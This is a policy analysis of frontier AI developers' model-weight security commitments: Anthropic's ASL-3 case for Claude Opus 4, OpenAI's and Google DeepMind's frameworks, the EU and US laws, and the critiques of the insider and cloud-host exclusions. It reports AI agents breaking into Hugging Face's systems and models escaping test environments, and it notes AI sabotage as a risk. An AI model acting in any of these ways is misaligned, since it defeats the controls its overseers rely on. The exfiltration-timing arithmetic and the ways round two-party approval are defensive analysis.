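Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) set out when ASL-3 would no longer suffice. It split the two existing capability areas, CBRN and AI R&D, into four thresholds. The lower threshold in each area, CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, required ASL-3 security. CBRN-4 applied to a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 security and deployment standards. AI R&D-5 applied to a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states.

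Anthropic defined the AI R&D-5 threshold as two years of progress in one, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that the effective computing power behind leading models grew about 35-fold a year in that period, the product of 4.2 for more computing, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for improvements made after the main training. Two years at that rate is 35², which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold. Squaring the rate magnifies any error in it, so if the true rate were 25-fold a year, the threshold would be about 600-fold.

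Anthropic had still not written the contents of ASL-4. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 capabilities before training an ASL-3 model, and it had sketched what the security might look like, including facilities built to intelligence-agency standards and several years of advance planning. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to define each level before reaching the previous one, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the required safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them.

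Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard by excluding more kinds of insider from the threats it covers. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole scheme as version 3.0, which no longer makes protection against states a firm condition.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for those that open a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

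For High capability in any of the three areas, OpenAI requires security controls that meet the same "High standard", set out in an appendix. As at Anthropic, these controls are due before other safeguards, and they must be in place while the company develops the model. Safeguards against misuse need only be ready before outsiders get access. High cybersecurity capability also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

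In the special case of self-improvement, security is the only safeguard OpenAI requires at the High level. A model reaches that level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires security then as much to prepare for the Critical level as to address the danger of the High model. Protection for the Critical level will take large investments, and OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on them by the time it reaches High.

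At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This goes beyond Anthropic's interim measures because it applies whether or not OpenAI plans a release. But the first requirement is a specification, which OpenAI writes itself, so a company under pressure could end the halt by adopting a modest standard. The framework requires the safeguards to minimise the risk sufficiently, but deciding what is sufficient takes the same kind of judgment.

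OpenAI has since had to apply this rule. Its post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced the company's first Critical designation, for the cybersecurity capabilities of a model called Astra. OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds, although it had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked the two developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said they made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training.

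OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews that the company required by November 2026, one before a model could move from research to internal use and another before it went to outsiders. The reviews mainly cover what the model itself might do, such as escape from its test environment, and don't establish that the weights are safe from theft. Some of the controls should help with both problems. For example, OpenAI now cuts its research clusters off from the live internet so that models can't get out, which should also obstruct a person trying to send the weights out.

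### Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels

Google DeepMind took its security benchmarks from RAND. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds. For models that could give serious help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends security broadly in line with SL2. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it.

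The numbered security levels make Google's framework easy to compare with others. For weapons, it recommends less protection than Anthropic's standard for a similar capability, which requires stopping organised criminals and terrorist organisations. On RAND's scale, that takes SL3, a higher level than Google recommends. Google's actual security may well exceed its recommendation, since the levels are minimums.

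Google is also less committed to its security levels than their precision suggests. It recommends them for the whole industry, reasoning that strict security at one company does little for society if others leave equally capable models exposed. Its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. Anthropic reserved a similar freedom in a footnote and attached duties to its use, while Google made the dependence on competitors part of its framework's basic approach.

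The table sets the three companies' rules side by side. It uses Anthropic's version 2.2, the last before the rewrite of 2026.

| Framework | Triggering capability | Security demanded | Attackers named | What the rule binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Helping people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons; automating an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 Security Standard | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders, untargeted state campaigns | Storage of the weights, training of comparable models, release |
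| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Substantial help to a state's CBRN programme | ASL-4 expected, contents not yet written | None specified | Training and release |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4 | States | Training and release |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High capability in any of three areas | Controls meeting OpenAI's High standard | None attached to the threshold | Development; other safeguards bind release and, for cybersecurity, large-scale internal use |
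| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical capability in any of three areas | To be specified | None attached to the threshold | All further development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Serious help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks | About RAND SL2 | Professional opportunists, through RAND's definition | A recommendation once a model reaches the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Greatly accelerating, or automating, AI research | About RAND SL3, or SL4 for automation | Syndicates and insiders, or leading state groups, through RAND's definitions | A recommendation once a model reaches the threshold |

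All three companies treat the automation of AI research as a reason for strong security. Anthropic and Google also ask for more protection for a model that can automate this research than for one that helps a novice make a weapon. A state could gain a great deal from a model that speeds up its own AI programme.

To assess weapons risks, Anthropic compares a model with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. These fixed baselines prevent the standard from slipping a little with every new release, but as open models improve, a capability that anyone can download could still trigger the security requirement.

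### What the law adds

A company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. A legal duty is harder to avoid, but legislators have been reluctant to say how much security is enough.

The European Union came closest to setting a fixed security level. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, explains what this involves. Its third draft, from March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least the goal of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, and to reach higher levels in time for the models that needed them.

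The final text of July 2025 has no such floor. Each signatory sets its own security goal by specifying which attackers its measures should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and the goal must reflect what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. The company largely decides whether to include states. The change let firms fit their defences to their models, but it removed the only number an official could have used to tell a signatory that its goal was too low.

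The Code requires signatories to put in place security measures that meet their goal, and an appendix lists what these should cover. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. Protection must last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one already available for download, which turns the argument about marginal risk into a rule for those models.

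California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The phrase most naturally means any weights the developer has not made public, including those of a commercial model that customers use over the internet. The law does not set a minimum level of security or specify what class of attacker developers must be able to stop.

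SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable, but only to the extent that it is specific. A commitment to stop organised crime is much easier to enforce than a commitment to "appropriate" controls. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, which works against the law's aim of informing the public.

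OpenAI (2026) published one such disclosure, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets the requirements of California and the EU Code. The company said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a security programme aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors check that controls have worked over a period. The programme protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logs.

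These are sensible controls, and several also appear in RAND's benchmarks. But OpenAI lists them without tying them to a class of attacker. A reader learns that more than one person must approve access, but not whether the controls together would stop a crime syndicate, let alone an intelligence service. The document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a systemic risk, while OpenAI's own definition of severe harm requires thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

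New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian model, relying on a published framework rather than a prescribed security level. Illinois SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring independent audits from 2028. Auditors can examine evidence that a company would never publish, such as access logs or the results of a simulated theft. But if they measure a developer against its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy.

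In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission itself demand such evidence from providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began to apply in August 2026. That month, Euractiv reported that the Commission had requested information about security practices. These requests let officials compare a company's security goal with its actual defences, but they are not findings that a company has broken the law. The answers could show how much protection the Commission considers "adequate" now that the Code no longer specifies SL3.

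## How did Anthropic conclude in 2025 that its security sufficed?

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 Security Standard to Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model at the time. It announced this on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic set out its public case in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, a 25-page report that covers misuse of the product and then theft of the weights. The part on theft lists the likely attackers, describes some of the controls and matches them to the standard's criteria, but contains much less about how well the controls work.

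### A precaution and a requirement

Anthropic launched its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the weaker ASL-2 standard because the model's ability to help with CBRN weapons was far enough below the threshold. But the model had improved on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected a later model to approach or cross the threshold soon. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger protection even if nobody had shown the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in running them.

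Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside specialists who probed it for dangerous help found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, another new model, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. These results did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating the model at launch and said it might return to ASL-2 protection if it found that Opus 4 had not.

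Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model for which the company could not rule out the need. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule this out for Opus 4, so by the time of the launch it could not use weaker security unless it supplied the missing evidence. The company presented its decision as a precaution, noting that the policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. That is a fair description of only the early preparation.

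The policy required the same level of security even if Anthropic was unsure that the model needed it. Anthropic warned that its initial implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", but under the policy, uncertainty about the model did not excuse weaker protection.

Anthropic also had to establish that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections, and concluded that it did not. The security case depends on this finding because the ASL-3 standard does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic. If Opus 4 could have substantially helped a state's weapons programme, strong defences against criminals would not have been enough.

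### The evidence for each criterion

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force when Opus 4 launched, set four criteria for the ASL-3 Security Standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has since replaced it. The table matches the evidence in Anthropic's report to each criterion, with the broad second criterion split into three.

| Criterion | Evidence offered | Not published |
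|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | List of attackers; six attack vectors; consultation with outside partners; red-team exercises | How likely each vector is; what the exercises found |
| Security frameworks: controls | More than 100 new controls, a few of them described in detail | The full list; how much of the company each control covers |
| Security frameworks: staffing | 5.2% of employees in security and related roles, against an expected 5–10% | The number of staff; which roles count as related |
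| Security frameworks: existing guidance | SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates; use of US government standards | A comparison with RAND's benchmarks |
| Audits | Outside audits of the initial design of the ASL-3 controls; penetration tests; rewards for reporting flaws | The auditors' findings; whether the finished controls work |
| Third-party environments | A list of controls that partners must have | Evidence that partners have them |

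The six attack vectors cover three stages of a theft. Four are ways to get in: compromising employees' devices, tampering with software or other supplies, physical intrusion (which includes coercing staff), and attacking systems hosted in the cloud. The fifth, privilege escalation, is expanding limited access once inside. The sixth, exfiltration, is getting the data out. An outside thief would normally have to succeed at all three stages, so the company has more than one chance to stop the attack.

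This outline is sensible but too coarse for a reader to check for gaps. RAND's study covers similar threats with a list of 38 attack routes. Anthropic said that outside partners had checked whether its analysis was comprehensive and that it had used simulated attacks to find controls it had overlooked. It did not say which gaps these exercises found. The analysis also leaves out some of Anthropic's staff, because an amendment eight days before the announcement had excluded insiders who can obtain access to systems that process the weights.

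The activation report cites more than 100 new controls, while Anthropic's announcement refers to more than 100 different controls without calling them all new. Either way, the number is a limited measure of security, because a hundred minor improvements to office laptops would protect the weights less than one reliable barrier around the machines that store them.

Anthropic narrowly met its own expectation for security staffing, but the 5.2% was down from the previous year. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* (May 2024) reported that around 8% of employees worked in "security-adjacent areas", a proportion Anthropic expected to grow. The team could still have grown while its share fell. If a company grows from 500 employees to 1,000 and the share working on security drops from 8% to 5.2%, the number of security staff rises from 40 to 52. Anthropic may also have counted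 roles differently in the two years. A percentage of staff measures only effort, and a small expert team may protect a company better than a large one.

The outside audits are stronger evidence because someone other than Anthropic examined the plans. Anthropic said the audits produced important suggestions for improving the design of its controls. But a design audit shows only that the controls should work if staff build and use them properly. Checking whether they do work requires inspecting the finished system, and the activation report describes no results from the sampling of working controls that version 2.2 anticipated. The certificates also required audits, but these covered security management in general, and a company can hold the certificates without having faced a determined attempt to steal its weights.

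For models that run on other companies' systems, Anthropic listed what partners "must implement", including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, audit logs and protections against insiders. Listing these requirements doesn't establish that every partner had met them by the launch.

### How the main controls work

Under two-party control, which Anthropic had planned in 2024, a second person has to approve each request for temporary access to the weights. An employee acting alone, or an attacker who has taken over that employee's account or laptop, therefore still needs an approver. This addresses the compromise of insiders' devices, which *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* identified as the highest-risk route in the company's threat model.

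The control works only if the second person reads requests carefully, and someone who approves dozens of plausible ones a week may stop doing so. An attacker who had compromised an employee's laptop could also wait undetected until the employee made a genuine request, then misuse the approved session. Anthropic describes the control as a rule for employees, but servers that answer customers' questions have to keep the weights loaded all the time, so an intruder who took over one of those servers might never need to make a request.

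Binary allowlisting protects the laptops by letting them run only programs that the company has approved, whereas conventional antivirus software blocks programs that it recognises as harmful. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the hidden program fails to start. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with software that watches devices for signs of intrusion, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Skilled attackers can sometimes misuse an approved program or steal a login session without installing anything. Some of the organised cybercrime groups covered by the standard can do this, so Anthropic needs the other controls to stop them.

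An attacker might also try to change the code that enforces these rules. Anthropic therefore requires a cryptographic signature on every change and additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and it assigns teams to look after the critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks don't slow engineers down much.

### The arithmetic of bandwidth limits

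Anthropic considered egress bandwidth limits the control most specific to protecting weights. These limits restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems that store the weights. Because the weights file is very large, a low enough limit makes copying it slow, which gives the security team time to notice unusual traffic and block it.

The time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 4's weights, so suppose they take up one terabyte. Copying them would take about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second, or about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes per second.

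Neither limit stops the theft by itself, so the security team still has to detect the transfer and shut it down. Suppose that takes one day. By then the thief will have copied less than a tenth of the file at the lower rate, but at the higher rate will have finished more than 21 hours earlier. To keep the thief from finishing within the day, the limit has to be below about 11.6 megabytes per second, which is one terabyte divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day.

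A thief with access to suitable machines could also shrink the file before copying it, by storing each weight with fewer digits. Developers often do this to make a model cheaper to run, though it usually lowers quality somewhat. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and cut every copying time by three quarters.

| Data to copy | At 1 MB per second | At 10 MB per second | At 100 MB per second |
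|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 27.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours | 42 minutes |

These times assume the limit applies to all exits combined. If a thief can use ten routes at 1 megabyte per second each, the middle column applies. The limit must also leave room for legitimate traffic, such as the answers a model sends to customers, and a patient thief could hide the stolen data in that traffic. If nobody notices, even the lowest rate in the table only delays the theft by days. A person who carries out a storage drive avoids the network limit.

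Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". It expected the permitted transfer rates to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic published neither the rates nor how long it takes to detect a suspicious transfer, and each figure is of little use without the other.

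Work on the limits had already improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and by what route. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, in case that became necessary. But the limits were still incomplete when it activated the standard, so the case that its security sufficed in May 2025 has to rest mainly on the other controls.

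### From controls in place to "highly protected"

The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, and having more than 100 controls does not establish that it is. The threat model must include the routes a capable criminal group would choose, and the controls must cover every machine and account that matters. Above all, skilled attackers who face the controls must usually fail. Anthropic's public evidence supports the threat model reasonably well and the other two conditions only weakly.

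Anthropic's controls still had gaps at launch. Its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception is a device, account or program exempted from a rule, often because the rule would stop someone from working. Any large organisation is likely to have some, and how dangerous they are depends on where they are. Suppose allowlisting covers 990 of a company's 1,000 laptops. The gap may be minor if the other ten belong to the marketing department, but it could give an attacker a way in if they belong to researchers who can request access to the weights. Anthropic did not publish how many exceptions it had, how serious they were or how long they had been open.

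The best evidence on whether skilled attackers would fail is the result of attempts to break in. Anthropic said that it conducts red-team exercises and works with "world-class" outside testers who simulate attacks, but it did not say whether any of them got near the weights, how long they took, or whether the security team noticed. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the exercises support the conclusion that security was sufficient. They would support it strongly if experts spent months and got nowhere, but would count heavily against it if experts reached the weights in a week, until the company had fixed the flaw and tested again.

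The standard also has no threshold for passing. Anthropic can't have intended "most attackers" to mean simply most of the people who try, because the standard expressly covers organised cybercrime and Anthropic's summary of the policy uses the phrase "highly protected" for security against non-state attackers. Most people who try are probably opportunists, so a system could stop 900 amateurs, fail against ten competent gangs, and still have stopped almost 99% of its attackers. On the stricter reading, the gangs have to fail too, but the policy does not specify how often, or how much time and money an attack should take before Anthropic may count the weights as highly protected.

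In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that it believed its safeguards against misuse made it robust to persistent attempts at misuse, as the deployment standard requires. The report has no equivalent statement about security. It describes the security controls and then the improvements still under way, so readers have to infer from the activation itself that Anthropic considered the security standard met. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the company's internal case on misuse, comes closest to an explicit conclusion. It describes stealing the weights as "very challenging for the vast majority of attackers".

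### What a fuller public case looks like

Anthropic chose to publish much more in its deployment report. It began by explaining that it took the vague word "robust" to mean identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone make a CBRN weapon and creating significant obstacles to them. It acknowledged that others might reasonably read the standard more strictly, and explained why it did not.

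Anthropic then reported the results of a public challenge, in which 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of its classifiers. Only four got answers to all eight, and Anthropic estimated that each needed at least 33 hours. The company acknowledged that the classifiers in the finished product were smaller than those in the challenge and might be easier to defeat. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It also committed its Responsible Scaling Officer to investigate within 30 days if new information could materially weaken the case.

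Outsiders can dispute a case like this by arguing that one day in ten is too often, or by finding a jailbreak that took three hours instead of 33. The security case contains no comparable figure for them to dispute. Anthropic could have reported how many hours outside testers spent trying to reach the weights, what share of their attempts its monitoring caught, and how many serious exceptions remained open. These totals need not reveal which route the testers used.

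The gap also weakens the deployment case, because a thief doesn't have to get past the classifiers. Anthropic considered seven ways a would-be attacker might get sustained help from the model, two of which involve stolen weights. In one, the attacker steals the weights and runs the model privately. In the other, a thief makes a version without safeguards widely available and the attacker uses that. Anthropic judged both unlikely, mainly because of its ASL-3 security controls. For the second, it added that the thief would have to distribute the model without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down. This is a weak reassurance, since people who have already downloaded a copy can keep it and share it again.

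### Why Anthropic withheld the details

Anthropic described its controls only at a high level when it published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024. The main reason it gave was that it wanted to be transparent without compromising its defences. The activation report adds that Anthropic summarised many of the measures "for reasons of space" and because security professionals already know them.

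Anthropic has good reason to keep some of the missing information secret. An attacker could use a list of open exceptions to decide where to start, and a thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit could more easily stay below it. A full red-team report might describe flaws that the company has not yet fixed. Some of the other omissions are harder to justify this way. Publishing a definition of "highly protected" would not help anyone break in, nor would publishing an auditor's finding on whether the finished controls met it.

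Anthropic had earlier proposed something close to the second of these. In *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, it committed to having its safety and security measures "validated publicly or by disinterested experts". It suggested that a security standard could state a goal without fixing every control in advance, as long as detailed lists of controls, a review by disinterested experts and board approval followed. The experts could then see the sensitive details, and the public could rely on their verdict. The 2025 case refers to outside consultation and to audits of the early design, but includes no outside verdict on whether the finished system met the standard.

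In the online discussion of that post, a reader asked whether "validated" meant that the measures would be sufficient if implemented well, or that the company had implemented them well. An Anthropic employee replied that it probably meant a combination of the two, but that it was "very hard to validate" that security is sufficient against serious cyberattacks. This is reasonable, because no test can rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. A published test can still show that security is insufficient, and outsiders have more reason for confidence in a company that reports surviving several serious attempts than in one that only lists its controls.

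### The promised list of measures

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic gave only a preview of its ASL-3 security measures, based on a forthcoming RAND study. It promised to publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented once the study was out. RAND published the study in May 2024. When Anthropic replaced the policy that October, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, complained that the list had never appeared. He also found the new standard vaguer, because Anthropic had dropped many specific requirements.

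But the plans for ASL-3 that Anthropic published alongside the new policy listed 17 kinds of control. Anthropic intended to divide staff into several clearance levels, scan all third-party software, sweep its offices for listening devices and set up an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. It also planned tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights. Stein-Perlman overlooked these plans at first, and welcomed them when he found them. He also softened his complaint about vagueness after another commenter pointed out that the new standard was clearer about which attackers it covered and how Anthropic would check its defences. He came to think that fixing particular measures in advance could waste resources, though he added that a strong version of the more flexible approach would need external auditing.

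His complaint about the missing list is still partly justified. Anthropic had promised a list of measures already in place, but the October list describes non-binding plans. The company said that many of the measures were in operation but did not say which ones. However, it had not finished building ASL-3 security when RAND's study came out, so it could not have published a complete list of implemented measures then.

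The activation report of May 2025 came closer to what Anthropic had promised, because it describes measures the company had put in place. Several match the plans, including two-party control, allowlisting, decoys for intruders and checks on the origin of software. The report also describes bandwidth limits, which the October list doesn't mention. That addition supports the argument for flexibility, because a company bound to its 2024 list might have spent less on a control it had not yet thought to include.

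Anthropic's 2025 account doesn't include some other items from the plan, such as the clearance levels, the Executive Risk Council and the tools that keep researchers away from the weights. The tools matter most for a comparison with RAND, whose SL3 benchmark requires copy-resistant software for a similar purpose. Anthropic may well have introduced all three. It said that its summary left out some of the controls it had prepared for ASL-3, so a reader can't tell whether it dropped these items or just didn't list them.

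## Does Anthropic's standard cover insiders and cloud providers?

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard covers "internal employees" and "corporate espionage teams", but a footnote excludes many of the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic widened that exclusion eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's models run in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, and in November 2025 a critic's argument about those companies raised the question of whether the footnote also excludes their staff.

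### The amendment of May 2025

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic promised controls that would "mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer secretly working for an intelligence service. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, reduced the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded both sophisticated and state-compromised insiders.

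Anthropic defined these terms by access, not by skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. A talented hacker in the sales team is therefore a basic insider, and a researcher who can't hack but may request an hour on a training cluster is a sophisticated one. Anthropic had planned since 2024 to replace permanent access with short, approved sessions, but this doesn't shrink the excluded group, because anyone who may request a session is still a sophisticated insider. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the amended standard sets a lower target on this point.

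On its public list of policy versions, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". In the changelog, it gave separate reasons for the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security. At the weapons threshold, its concern was many people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For a model that could do an entry-level AI researcher's work, Anthropic worried mainly about the AI sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

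The argument about weapons is incomplete because a single thief could publish the weights for everyone. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but no less harmful. If theft matters as little as the argument about AI research implies for a model at that threshold, it is hard to see why the policy required ASL-3 security for it at all.

### Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the launch. He argued that if Anthropic had concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protection, and its controls met only the new, lower standard, it had been breaking its own policy until the amendment. He also suggested innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.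 It might also have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 after 14 May, though that would have left only eight days before release. Outsiders could not tell which of these had happened.

He also doubted that the change was minor, since Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. He guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff. That would affect protection against outside attackers too, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

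Under the amendment, Anthropic must still stop organised cybercriminals, whoever's account they use. Two-party approval and bandwidth limits hinder both hackers and dishonest employees. But the amendment gives up protection against advantages that only a willing insider has. An insider like this may know where the alarms are, can get a colleague's approval with a plausible story, and can take months over the theft.

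Greenblatt pointed to a less obvious drawback of the new wording. The easiest way for security-minded employees to judge their company's defences is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves. An engineer who found an easy way could have reported it as a breach of the policy under the old wording, but it may not be a breach under the new one.

Greenblatt thought the lower bar was defensible for biological weapons but far too low for AI research, because ASL-3 security has to protect every model between the entry-level-researcher threshold and the threshold for dramatic acceleration. He guessed that a model just past the lower threshold would speed up AI research about 1.5 times, and that Anthropic might not require stronger security until the speedup was around five times. Because rival companies and states would want to steal a model long before that point, he wanted the lower threshold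 to require ASL-4 security. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult.

The closest thing to a reply from Anthropic is its changelog, which it published before Greenblatt wrote. In it, Anthropic explained why it considered theft a secondary danger, but did not say whether it had met the old standard before changing it. Greenblatt thought temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 was not a big problem in itself, and that other developers had made worse commitments. He also accepted that strong security slows research, for example if a randomly chosen colleague has to inspect all the code whenever someone works directly with the weights. He mainly objected that the public had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

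### Weights in other companies' data centres

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a November 2025 post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

Habryka based his argument on the standard's list of attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at companies that host the weights. The standard excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks on zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Habryka thought this exclusion didn't apply to hosts. He argued that a host wouldn't need a zero-day to steal weights from its own machines, and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly be limited to ten groups.

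The point about zero-days is weak because the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, not the method it chooses, and Google employs specialists who look for zero-days. The point about numbers is better. In any case, neither Anthropic employee who answered him relied on this exclusion.

Habryka looked at the cloud regions where customers can use Claude and inferred that its weights are in many Amazon and Google data centres. A partnership announced that day would add Microsoft's. The data centres appeared to be ordinary commercial sites, and he doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter.

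A host's espionage team with a senior executive behind it would have almost unlimited physical access. It could edit the logs, or wait until Anthropic requested a new server and redirect the request to a machine of its own. Habryka argued that a competent team with this access could extract the weights without much difficulty, since it is very hard to stop someone who controls a machine from copying its memory. As evidence, he cited an Anthropic paper describing what data centres would need to do to prevent this. Most of these measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper's framing as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts fell short. His inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a company can recommend measures that some of its suppliers already use.

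He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He didn't call its choice of hosts reckless, and he had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious. He wanted to know whether the written policy constrained the company at all. In a postscript he guessed, with much less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were weak enough that a wider range of attackers could get in without an executive's help.

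### Two replies from Anthropic

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applies ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even if its senior executives wanted to, and said a yes would satisfy him. By Habryka's account, Clinton then replied that the May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

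Clinton said publicly that the hosts' sites meet the standard, and later said that the standard doesn't cover this attack. Both can be true, but a reader who saw only the public answer might think Anthropic was claiming that it could withstand a hostile cloud provider.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, argued openly that the amendment put the scenario out of scope. He treated this as separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. The exchange left disagreements over what the policy's words mean, what the controls can stop, and whether this kind of theft matters.

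### Who counts as an insider

Habryka and everyone he asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky thought the word naturally includes people at other companies who have authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He argued that such people pose the same problem wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. The standard excludes more people on Karnofsky's reading than on Habryka's.

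| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Size of the excluded group |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to systems that process weights | 50 to 100, as Habryka and others he asked had assumed |
| Anyone, at Anthropic or a host, with access to those systems | 2,000 to 3,000, in Habryka's estimate |
| Anyone, at Anthropic or a host, with authorised access to the weights | No figure; Karnofsky thought most of them work at Anthropic |

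Habryka's two estimates differ by a factor of 20 to 60. Both are guesses by an outsider, which Anthropic could replace with a count.

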